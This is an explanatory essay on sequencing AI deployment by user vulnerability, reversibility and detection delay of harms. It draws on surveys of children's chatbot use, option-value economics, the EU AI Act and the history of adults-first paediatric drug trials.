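# Sequencing AI deployment by user vulnerability and reversibility of harm

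## What it means to deploy AI in an order

A deployment order is a rule for which users, uses or features to include first when releasing an AI system, which to add later, and what evidence is needed before adding them. Drug regulation has rules like this, under which a new medicine normally goes to adult volunteers before children. Most consumer AI has no such rules. A company that launches a chatbot tends to open it to the whole public at about the same time, with a minimum age in the terms of use and often little to enforce it.

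Suppose an AI product may cause harm that nobody yet understands. Someone has to use it before anyone can learn about the harm, and the first users carry more of the risk. Deploying the product in an order means choosing who goes first and who goes last. An intuitive answer is to leave until last the most vulnerable people and the uses whose harms are hardest to undo or notice. These are separate criteria, and a rule that follows one can ignore the others. For example, a law that bars children under 18 from using chatbots still lets a confused eighty-year-old take medical advice from one on launch day.

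### What can go in an order

The most familiar way to order deployment is by groups of people. Adults get a product before teenagers, or teenagers before younger children. The minimum age of 13 on the most popular chatbots is a weak version of this.

A hospital might instead order deployment by domain of use. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026), a proposal for hospital AI, recommends starting with documentation or scheduling, where clinical risk is lower, before moving to areas such as imaging and bed management. The patients are the same throughout, and the order depends on the risk of the task.

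Companies can also deploy AI feature by feature. Character.AI runs a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system used or designed for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. K-12 Dive reported that in late 2025 the company decided to end open-ended chat for users under 18 while letting them make videos, stories and streams with its AI characters. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, dates the change to 25 November 2025. The rule sorts by both age group and feature, because users under 18 can still use the app but not open-ended chat, the feature that most resembles a relationship.

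Finally, a developer can order deployment by number of users. In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a small or selected group and widens access in steps. Capping the number of users limits how many people a fault can hurt, but it does not control who they are. The first thousand users may well include a depressed fifteen-year-old unless the developer also orders access by user group.

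### Vulnerability, reversible harm and detection delay

A person is more vulnerable if the same system behaviour is more likely to injure them, or if they are less able to avoid, report or recover from the injury. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Most adults would have known to ignore the suggestion. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, use the case to argue that companies test AI against an imagined typical adult.

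*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much the safety of AI advice depends on who receives it. The researchers collected answers from three leading AI models to everyday questions about health and money. Another model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without knowing anything about the person asking and then with a profile of that person. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The two-point gap is a rough figure because the researchers did not check the scoring model against human experts on any large scale, but scores were lower for highly vulnerable people across all three models and both subjects.

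The people in those profiles were vulnerable because of some combination of low income, debt, isolation, chronic illness and poor technical skills, and age was at most part of the reason. Williams and Scurrell reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They name five factors that affect whether a system's behaviour injures someone: how well a person understands what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skill they hand over, how much damage their decisions can do, and how likely the system is to displace human company. They judge that four of the five pose an elevated risk after 65, more than at any other stage of life. Their assessment is a synthesis of earlier research, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, "the most vulnerable last" and "children last" are different rules.

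Harm is reversible if the person can afterwards return to roughly the state they would otherwise have been in. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), lists reversibility among eleven dimensions of harm, along with whether a harm happens once or accumulates. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, which applies from December 2027, the European Commission must consider several criteria before it adds a use to the law's high-risk list, including how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome, whether the people affected are in a weak position because of their age or circumstances, and how large the benefit is. The article also says that an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule is a sensible guard against optimistic companies, but it gives little help to anyone deciding which of two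 uses that could harm health should be deployed later.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a harm and when someone able to act recognises both the harm and its cause. A parent, for example, may see within weeks that a child has become withdrawn but never connect it with a chatbot. Children also do not reliably report trouble. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among chatbot users, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only 33% of that group had told a trusted adult about the most recent time.

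### Why withdrawing a product does not undo its harm

A deployment is reversible if the company can withdraw it. Withdrawal stops new harm but does not undo harm already done. For example, classmates still have a copied image on their phones, and students do not get back a year of missed writing practice. Some releases cannot even be withdrawn. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

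Taking a product away can also hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended a service that people used for companionship. It tracks the language of related Reddit forums before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Several of these effects were larger when the change disrupted more of what had sustained the relationship.

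The data describe whole forums and cannot show what happened to any one person. The sample is also biased, because the researchers counted changes short of a complete loss of access only if users had visibly objected to them. Still, a company that plans to give teenagers a companion and withdraw it if problems appear should not assume that withdrawal is harmless. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users felt that companies had aimed age restrictions at sexual content but had also taken away comfort and creative play. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced users' sense of loss, so how a company withdraws a companion probably matters.

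### Five harms, sorted by reversibility and ease of detection

Researchers have measured little of what follows, so the placements are estimates. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI.

| Harm | Can the person recover? | Will anyone notice? | What makes the placement uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer in a homework tool | Usually: a teacher corrects it | Yes, if someone marks the work | Many small errors, or a habit of not trying, may leave a gap that no single answer reveals |
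| Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot | Unknown, and likely to vary by person | Slowly: it builds over months and looks like ordinary phone use | Distress may cause the use, follow from it, or both |
| A sexual deepfake of a pupil | Only in part: copies keep circulating | Usually, once classmates share it openly | The victim may find out late, or tell nobody |
| A wrong medicine dose | Anything from full recovery to death | Quickly for a large overdose, slowly for a small error repeated daily | It depends on the drug and the patient, and a doctor may blame the illness |
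| A wrongly refused care claim | The refusal is reversible on appeal; health lost in the meantime may not be | The refusal is obvious, the fault behind it is not | One letter rarely shows whether software or a fair judgement produced it |

Dependence is the hardest row to place. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, describes a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship of several months with a Character.AI persona. It points out that no single message in such an exchange has to cross a safety threshold, so checking each message separately can miss the harm altogether. At the milder end, 42% of the children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey who used AI daily said a month without it would be hard. Only 11% said very hard, and the question covered AI of every kind, including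 homework help, so children who said they would miss it are not necessarily dependent on it.

In the homework row, one wrong answer does little harm, but a pupil may not catch the error alone, since only 35% of the children in that survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Williams and Scurrell also suspect that handing a skill over to AI while still learning it stunts the skill, though they call this a hypothesis that needs measurement. If they are right, the homework row should be split in two, with wrong answers at the mild end of the table and stunted skills close to dependence.

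The stakes are plainer in medicine. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing AI models for bias according to the harm at stake, treats irreversibility as one of three grounds for ranking uses and gives the example of a misdiagnosis that delays life-saving treatment. In the Common Sense Media survey, 57% of young AI users had sought information or advice about their health or body. That figure covers everything from acne to medication and doesn't measure how often anyone acts on a wrong dose.

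In the two remaining rows, the injured person may never have used the system. Jiao and colleagues recount how pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had not used the app. An age limit that worked would have stopped the makers, who were also pupils, so the researchers go slightly too far in concluding that controls on the user cannot prevent such a case. An age limit would not have stopped an adult with the same photographs, however. The refused claim is a clearer example. Williams and Scurrell cite allegations from 2023 that an insurer used predictive software to deny elderly patients care after hospital. Ordering deployment by user cannot protect a patient whose insurer is the user, but ordering it by domain could, by keeping the software out of decisions to refuse care until someone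 had tested it on less consequential work.

### How many children already use AI

Any deployment order for children starts late, because many teenagers already use AI companions. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and over half used one at least a few times a month. The organisation campaigns for a ban on companions for minors. Its definition of companions was broad and included general chatbots such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb, a researcher on the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with the general models behind them.

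Surveys that ask narrower questions find much lower rates of use. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that, as of autumn 2025, 16% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The gap between 12% and 72% probably comes mostly from the wording of the questions. Figures for chatbot use of any kind are less doubtful. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers in which 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter of all respondents used one daily.

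The newest figures cover younger children. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October by Common Sense Media's research arm, draws on a national sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Use rises from 36% at age nine to 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen, the official minimum age for popular chatbots. The March survey found higher chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds, at 58%, perhaps because the October figures seem to concern free time. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 5,500 school pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Ninety percent had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or when stressed or lonely.

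British numbers are lower. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, puts AI use at 56% of those aged 8 to 17, with 11% having used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. Data on the youngest children come mainly from parents. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, parents put chatbot use at 3% for ages 5 to 7, 7% for 8 to 10 and 15% for 11 to 12. Those figures are from May 2025, about ten months before the March 2026 survey of children, and include only use that parents know about.

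For existing chatbots, then, "children last" would mean taking something away from most American teenagers, with the drawbacks that withdrawal brings. Children could be made to wait only for new products and features. Even then, an age limit on accounts would miss much of their contact with AI. Three-quarters of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey had seen AI summaries in search results, which need no account, and 44% of the young AI users had used AI on a school device.

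The proposals differ over which uses of AI should come last and whether to sort users by group at all. One would delay uses that could cause irreversible or hidden harm, whoever the users are, because waiting keeps the choice open until people know more. Another would give adults access first. Children would either follow as evidence builds up, as in drug regulation, or be kept off certain products by law until a set age or date. Supporters of age-appropriate design would include children from the start if companies build and configure the product for their age. Many AI developers prefer to release early in small steps and correct faults as they appear in use. Opponents of sorting by group argue that age and diagnosis poorly predict who will be harmed, and that exclusion can harm the people it is meant to protect.

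## The case for putting irreversible and hidden harms last

Holding a product back deprives people of whatever good it would have done them. Some economists argue that the delay is still justified when the product might do harm that nobody can undo. The same reasoning can cover harm that nobody would notice in time to stop. On this view, developers could release a homework checker early and a companion chatbot late, for adults as well as children. The argument began in environmental economics, with the question of when to build on wild land.

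### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) laid the groundwork, along with a paper Claude Henry published the same year on what he called the irreversibility effect. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version of the argument. In each of two periods, a planner must choose whether to preserve or develop a tract of land, and development is permanent. The planner doesn't yet know which use will be worth more in the second period, but will know by the time it starts.

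The planner can compare the options in two ways. The quick way is to replace the uncertain future with its average and pick the option with the higher total. The better way accounts for the fact that, if the land is still wild in period two, the planner will know by then which use is better and can choose it. Choosing after the answer is known is never worse than choosing before, so the second method values preservation at least as highly as the first. The difference is the option value. Developing the land at once is worth the same under both methods, since it leaves nothing to decide later. Allowing for learning can therefore only strengthen the case for waiting. Fisher concedes that the quick method "may seem irrational" and that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, had used it.

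Even a planner who is not averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes gains from waiting, but only if waiting brings knowledge. An OECD chapter on the subject lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If a company delays a chatbot for two years and nobody studies it in the meantime, the delay achieves nothing. Even when waiting has a positive option value, a product can be so useful that releasing it now is still the better choice.

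### A worked example over two periods

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real product.

An AI product brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. It is harmful with probability 0.3, in which case it also does 30 units of harm to its users in each period. The expected harm is 9 per period, so if nobody learns whether the product is harmful, each period of use has an expected net benefit of 10 − 9 = 1.

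Suppose outside researchers can find out during period one whether the product is harmful, even if nobody is using it. If everyone waits, they get nothing in period one and use the product in period two only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If everyone adopts at once and cannot go back, they get the average of 1 twice, or 2. If they adopt at once and can stop, they get 1 in period one and 7 in period two, or 8. Waiting is therefore much better than irreversible adoption but slightly worse than reversible adoption, which supports delaying products whose adoption is irreversible, but not all products.

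A planner using the quick method would value waiting at only 1, the average from adopting blindly in period two, and would adopt at once because adopting now is worth 2. The option value is 7 − 1 = 6, and including it reverses the decision. Investment theorists use a slightly different measure, the gain from being able to postpone at all, which here is 7 − 2 = 5. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats them as two concepts, and they give different numbers in this example.

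If people can stop using the product but nobody notices the harm, they have no reason to stop, so they get 1 in each period, for a total of 2. Irreversible adoption gives the same total, which is why this position groups hidden harms with irreversible ones.

However, this grouping holds, and waiting is worth 7, only if research before release would find harms that ordinary use conceals. That is plausible for a slow harm such as dependence on an AI companion, because a trial before release can compare users with similar people who have no access. That comparison group disappears once nearly everyone has the product.

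If only use can reveal the harm, however, people who wait reach period two knowing no more than before, and waiting is worth just 1. Adopting in period one is worth more in every case. It gives 2 if adoption is irreversible or the harm goes unnoticed, and 8 if adoption is reversible and the harm is noticed. This is partly because the product was a good bet on average to begin with. If the probability of harm is 0.4, a period of blind use is worth −2. Irreversible adoption or unnoticed harm then gives −4, and it would be better never to adopt. Reversible adoption with noticed harm still gives −2 + 6 = 4.

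A pilot lies between waiting and full release. Suppose 1% of users try the product in period one, and this is enough to reveal whether it is harmful. If the pilot is reversible, it is worth 0.01 in period one and 7 in period two, or 7.01 in total. If it is irreversible, the 1% remain stuck with a product that may be harmful, which lowers the total by 0.06 on average, to 6.95.

| Choice in period one | If research without users can reveal the harm | If only use can reveal it |
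|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 7 | 1 |
| Everyone adopts and cannot go back | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone adopts, can stop, and the harm is noticed | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone adopts, can stop, and the harm goes unnoticed | 2 | 2 |
| Reversible pilot on 1% of users that reveals the truth | 7.01 | 7.01 |
| Irreversible pilot on 1% of users that reveals the truth | 6.95 | 6.95 |

So far all users have been alike. Suppose instead that the same fault causes a loss of 60 rather than 30 for one group. If that group adopts at once, with the option to stop, it gets −8 in period one and 7 in period two, for a total of −1. If it waits while others go first, it gets 7. The more vulnerable group should therefore wait, even though everyone else does better by starting now, as long as it can learn what it needs to know from the others' experience.

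### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of a whole economy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the same reasoning to an economy of many sectors. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

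They assume that damage rises in proportion to the technology's capability, reasoning that a system that writes better also produces better disinformation. In their main case, the damage in a sector is at least as large as the technology's entire output there, so any sector that can return to the old technology should do so.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption for what follows is that evidence arrives with time alone, no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were. While no disaster occurs, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), so each quiet year makes a disaster look less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set the expected wait for a disaster, if one is coming, at 20 years. With those figures, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

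A sector should switch when the gain from using the new technology now exceeds the expected loss from being caught by a disaster. In the simple case where the technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − h) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g)]

N and O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g and h, and r is the planner's discount rate. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Damage is δ times the new technology's output. The bracket is the loss if the sector cannot switch back, which equals the old technology's output, given up for good, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output.

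If sectors differ only in δ, the condition becomes a cut-off. A sector should adopt once its δ is below a damage threshold L:

L = 1 + (r − g) × [(1 − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(r − h)]

The threshold rises as μ falls and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so the least dangerous sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. Adoption is gradual because a disaster would trap many sectors if all of them had switched at once, while sectors that wait forgo only the new technology's advantage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

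### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the adoption path with an old technology that grows 2% a year and a new one that grows either 2.6% or 3.8%. They assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. Under their formula, the first sectors switch around year 18 with slower growth and around year 9 with faster growth. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one, so faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later.

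The reason is the last term of the condition, the loss that grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 500. Being trapped therefore causes a much larger loss when the technology improves quickly. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future and will still be available after the delay.

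This result depends on damage growing with capability. In an appendix to the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) hold the damage fixed, and faster growth then calls for faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where damage is smaller than output. Some harms to users probably grow with capability and others don't. A companion that gets better at conversation may well become harder to leave. Wrong medicine doses should become rarer as models improve, so the case for slowing down to avoid them weakens over time.

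The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. The starting probability of 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to account for lesser misuses. The range of damages is an assumption, and growth of 3.8% is so close to the discount rate that small changes greatly affect the result. Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt and advise caution. The order is more reliable than the dates, because the most dangerous sectors go last whatever the starting probability, so long as sectors differ only in potential damage.

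### Why one rule for every sector is not enough

Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it does. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. If the sectors where AI does society the most harm are the ones where companies lose least, those sectors will adopt it first when they should adopt it last. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

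A uniform tax across sectors cannot correct this. It makes everyone adopt later, but companies still move in the order of their own expected losses. Taxes set separately for each sector could produce the right order. The ideal tax is higher where adoption is harder to reverse and where more of the damage falls on other people. But setting these taxes requires detailed knowledge of the damage, which regulators seldom have.

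Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a cruder rule. Sectors whose potential damage exceeds a cut-off may not use the technology until a set date, while other sectors may use it freely. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a supervised trial. They prove that, when companies bear less than the full damage, some version of the rule always improves on no regulation. If private damage is lower in sectors where social damage is higher, the rule does at least as well as any uniform tax. The regulator must be able to tell, at least roughly, which sectors are dangerous.

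Like the uniform tax, a single safety standard or minimum age for all chatbots slows both homework helpers and companions and lets the market decide which comes first. Companion makers earn more when users become attached, so they may have the least reason to hold back where dependence is most likely. Acemoglu and Lensman write about sectors of the economy rather than consumer products, but they note that their results stay the same if each sector faces its own disaster. It is therefore reasonable to apply their argument to particular uses of AI.

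### Gans's reply: some harms appear only in use

The main reply to Acemoglu and Lensman is Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Gans keeps their assumptions that harm is uncertain but would outweigh the benefit, and that adoption may be irreversible, but he changes the assumption about learning. In their model, evidence arrives at a rate that does not depend on how many people use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his model, if AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in period one equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so nothing is learned without adoption.

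When adoption is reversible, this favours releasing the technology to everyone at once, even if the planner expects it to do more harm than good on average. In the worked example, use without learning breaks even when the probability of harm is one in three. With the kind of learning Gans describes, the break-even probability rises to one in two, because the planner expects to lose 5 in the first period and gain 5 in the second by continuing only if the product proves safe.

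When adoption is irreversible, a planner who initially thinks the technology is worthwhile on average should adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimist who would otherwise have stayed out may adopt a little to learn more. In the worked example, Gans's rule gives the best result when about 58% of users adopt in period one. That result is worth roughly 3.04, compared with 2 for full adoption and 1 for waiting. So even on his assumption, irreversible harm is a reason to delay adoption for many users.

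Small pilots are worth much less under his rule, because a pilot on 1% of users has only a 1% chance of exposing a harmful product. The reversible pilot is then worth about 1.07 instead of 7.01. The case for starting small, like the case for waiting, depends on how much can be learned from a few people.

Both sides qualify their positions. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose their assumption for simplicity, and argue in its defence that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might speed up learning and so justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that testing before release works where results carry over to real life, as with drugs and building codes, but doubts that it works as well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. He suggests that generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment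 harder, but over a longer period give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial could detect the loss of motivation but miss the new ways of learning.

The two assumptions suit different harms. A rare and sudden injury may not appear until very many people use a product, which fits Gans's assumption. Detecting a slow injury depends more on time than on the number of users, since a million people using an AI companion for a month cannot show what five years of use does to one of them. Slow harms do not quite fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption either, because somebody still has to use the product for those five years.

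Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between the two. In their model, the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first few users and then more slowly, reaching certainty at some sample size. If 1% of users is enough for certainty, the reversible pilot in the worked example is worth 7.01. If certainty requires all users, and the chance of learning rises with the square root of the share of users, a 1% pilot has a 10% chance of learning something and is worth 1.61.

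They conclude that a regulator should permit full release when uncertainty is low and otherwise require a limited test, after which it should approve the product or order its withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a test. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reach a related result for a regulator who does not know how a developer learns about harms. The safest policy in their model leaves development untaxed up to a hard limit.

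Limiting the number of users still leaves open who the first users should be. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that all households are identical, so their model cannot show whether a test should include vulnerable people. They also assume that a release can be reversed. If it cannot, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, their rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid the product based on its expected value.

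Another alternative to waiting is to let companies release products and make them pay for any harm. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that an optimistic developer will underestimate what it will owe, and that limited liability caps what a company can lose. They add that courts may struggle to measure a harm or link it to a particular model, which is most difficult for the harms at issue here. A company is unlikely to pay for dependence that nobody has traced to its chatbot, and payment cannot restore what a person has lost if the harm is irreversible.

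### Where law and policy already use these criteria

Legislators reached similar ideas without the mathematics. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act and other American statutes that stress irreversible effects. He describes a precautionary principle under which society forgoes some benefits to keep things as they are while it gathers information. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, had warned that "irreversible" is poorly defined, because time runs one way and every loss is in some sense irreversible. A rule that delays deployments that risk irreversible harm therefore needs to define how much lasting damage counts, or it will delay every deployment.

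The same difficulty arises under the EU AI Act, because Article 7(2) includes reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected among the criteria for adding uses to the Act's high-risk list. The Commission must consider the available technical means when judging reversibility, and must also weigh how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

The EU has postponed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Even when they take effect, a company may release a high-risk system as soon as it meets them, without waiting for experience with safer uses. The law resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's scheme in that it treats sectors differently according to the damage they could do. They cite the original 2021 proposal for the Act as an example of this, and recommend that regulators update such rules as the technology and the evidence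 change.

Irreversibility also appears in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not binding, but they apply to all companies. Under them, the severity of a harm depends on its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character", meaning how far the people affected can be restored to their earlier position. A company that cannot address every risk at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable, and it should pay particular attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability. This ranking is close to the one the economists propose, but it applies to the order in which a company addresses harms rather than the order in which it releases products.

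Both texts give less attention to hidden harms, and neither has a separate criterion for how long a harm would take to notice. One criterion in Article 7(2) is whether a use has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown, for instance, by reports to the authorities. That works well for a deepfake that a whole school has seen. But a harm that builds up over months and nobody connects with the product will generate few reports, so the product will look safer by this measure than it is.

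## The case for adults first: how drug trials admit children

In the worked example, the users who stood to lose most did best by waiting, as long as they could learn what they needed from people who went first. Medical research has followed a similar order for half a century, exposing adults to the risks before children. Rules of this kind helped curb abusive research on children, but they also left doctors guessing how to treat young patients.

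*Research Involving Children* (1977) states the adults-first rule most clearly. It is a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress set up in 1974 to write ethical guidelines for research on people. The report's Recommendation 2(B) allows a study to include children only if, "where appropriate", researchers have worked "first on animals and adult humans, then on older children", before they involve infants.

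Researchers study adults first to find out how large the risk is and whether the work is likely to yield useful knowledge. The Commission put older children ahead of infants because older children are less vulnerable, can better understand a study and agree to it, and can better describe how it affects them. The words "where appropriate" allow for conditions that have no parallel in animals or adults, such as the breathing disorders of premature babies. For these conditions, researchers may begin with children, starting with older children where possible.

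The Commission wanted researchers to include children. It listed treatments that doctors had given to children without proper study. Sound evidence had shown that chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, was generally safe in adults, but nobody could predict from that evidence how it would affect newborns. It killed many of them because their bodies could not yet break it down. High concentrations of oxygen helped premature babies survive but blinded thousands before researchers found the cause. In the 1940s doctors irradiated infants' necks and chests to try to prevent sudden death, and thyroid cancers were still appearing 20 to 30 years later.

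### How a new drug reaches children today

In the United States, an ethics board must approve each drug trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs, describes the principle of scientific necessity in *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), which it still lists as a draft. Under this principle, the board should check that a trial includes children only if researchers need them to answer an important question about children's health. If adult trials can show that a drug works and the result also applies to children, researchers should use adults.

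The board then sorts the trial by risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Safeguards for Children in Clinical Investigations* (2001) has four categories.

| Kind of trial | What the board must find | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal risk | The risk is no greater than in daily life or a routine check-up | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, but the child may benefit directly | The likely benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with other treatments | One parent can be enough |
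| Slightly more than minimal risk, with no direct benefit | The trial is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has | Normally both parents |
| Any other trial | It could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the head of the FDA approves it after expert advice and public comment | Normally both parents |

Children who are capable of agreeing must normally agree too. The board can override a refusal if the trial offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere.

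A single blood draw can count as minimal risk, but a dose of an experimental drug rarely does. In the third category, the FDA expects any harm to be temporary and reversible, so a researcher may not risk lasting harm to a child who stands to gain nothing. The agency also wants boards to judge each procedure separately. Otherwise, researchers could use a promising drug to justify a risky scan that does nothing for the child.

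A company does not have to prove that a drug works in adults before it starts trials in children. If a rare disease kills most patients young, there may be too few adults to study, or those who survive to adulthood may have a milder form.

For most drugs, however, adults still come first. Karst (2026), a lawyer, explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA) lets the FDA require studies in children when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of giving the drug. Most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. The FDA can waive the studies or defer them until after it approves the drug for adults. A company with a deferral must report its progress every year, according to the text of the law on govinfo.

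The European Union makes companies plan paediatric studies earlier. Under a regulation in force since 2007, a company must agree a paediatric investigation plan with the European Medicines Agency, normally by the time it finishes its first adult studies of how the body handles the drug. It must submit the results when it applies to sell the drug, unless the agency has deferred or waived the studies. A company that completes its plan can earn six more months of protection from competitors.

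### Extrapolation from adults to children

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may conclude from adult trials that a drug works in children if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both groups. Companies therefore do not have to repeat every adult trial in children, though the FDA usually wants some data from children, such as how quickly their bodies clear the drug.

The FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024) is the American edition of an international guideline on using adult data to assess drugs for children. Researchers compare adults and children on the disease, how the drug behaves in the body, and how patients respond to treatment. They write down what they know and what they don't, then design studies to fill the gaps. If the groups are very similar, it may be enough to find the dose that gives children the same blood concentration as adults. If they differ a lot,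 the company may need to run a full randomised trial.

A disease can be more or less similar in adults and children, and the similarity may hold for only part of it. Most causes of heart failure differ between the two groups, but one, a weakened and enlarged heart muscle, is similar in both. Researchers can therefore extrapolate from adults to children with that cause, but not to other children with heart failure. They can also rule out a benefit. For example, a drug will not work in babies under six months old if it acts only on a receptor they lack at that age.

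Safety is harder to extrapolate from adults to children. Regulators used to reject such extrapolation almost entirely and now accept it in part. They still want more data from children when a drug belongs to a new class or may affect people differently by age. Corticosteroids, for example, slow children's growth. No adult trial could have detected this, because adults have stopped growing.

### What the wait cost children

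Doctors had to treat sick children whether or not anyone had studied the drugs in children. In 1968 the pharmacologist Harry Shirkey called such children "therapeutic orphans". The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) cites a survey showing that about 80% of the medicines in the 1991 edition of a standard American drug directory had no prescribing information for children.

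That figure includes drugs for illnesses that children rarely get, so it probably overstates the problem. The FDA counted only the new drugs from 1991 to 1997 that children might need, and found that 62% had no information for children on the label when first approved.

Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for a group its label does not cover, a practice called off-label use. In 1994, American doctors prescribed ten drugs more than five million times to children in age groups for which the label had no information or only a disclaimer. These included nearly 350,000 prescriptions of the antidepressant Prozac for children under 16. European studies suggest that at least a third of children in hospital received drugs off-label, as did up to 90% of newborns in intensive care. The Institute of Medicine accepts that many of these children benefited. Others probably got doses too low to work or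 high enough to poison them.

Paediatricians objected in 1977, the same year the Commission reported. Jane Henney, then head of the FDA, recounts their argument in the Institute of Medicine's *Rational Therapeutics for Infants and Children* (2000). The American Academy of Pediatrics held that every prescription for a child had become an essentially uncontrolled experiment, and that keeping such a system was unethical. Children were already taking the risks of research without its safeguards, and doctors learned little from what happened to them. Many experts had thought it unethical to test drugs on children, but the Academy persuaded them that failing to do so was unethical.

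### Incentives, duties and delays

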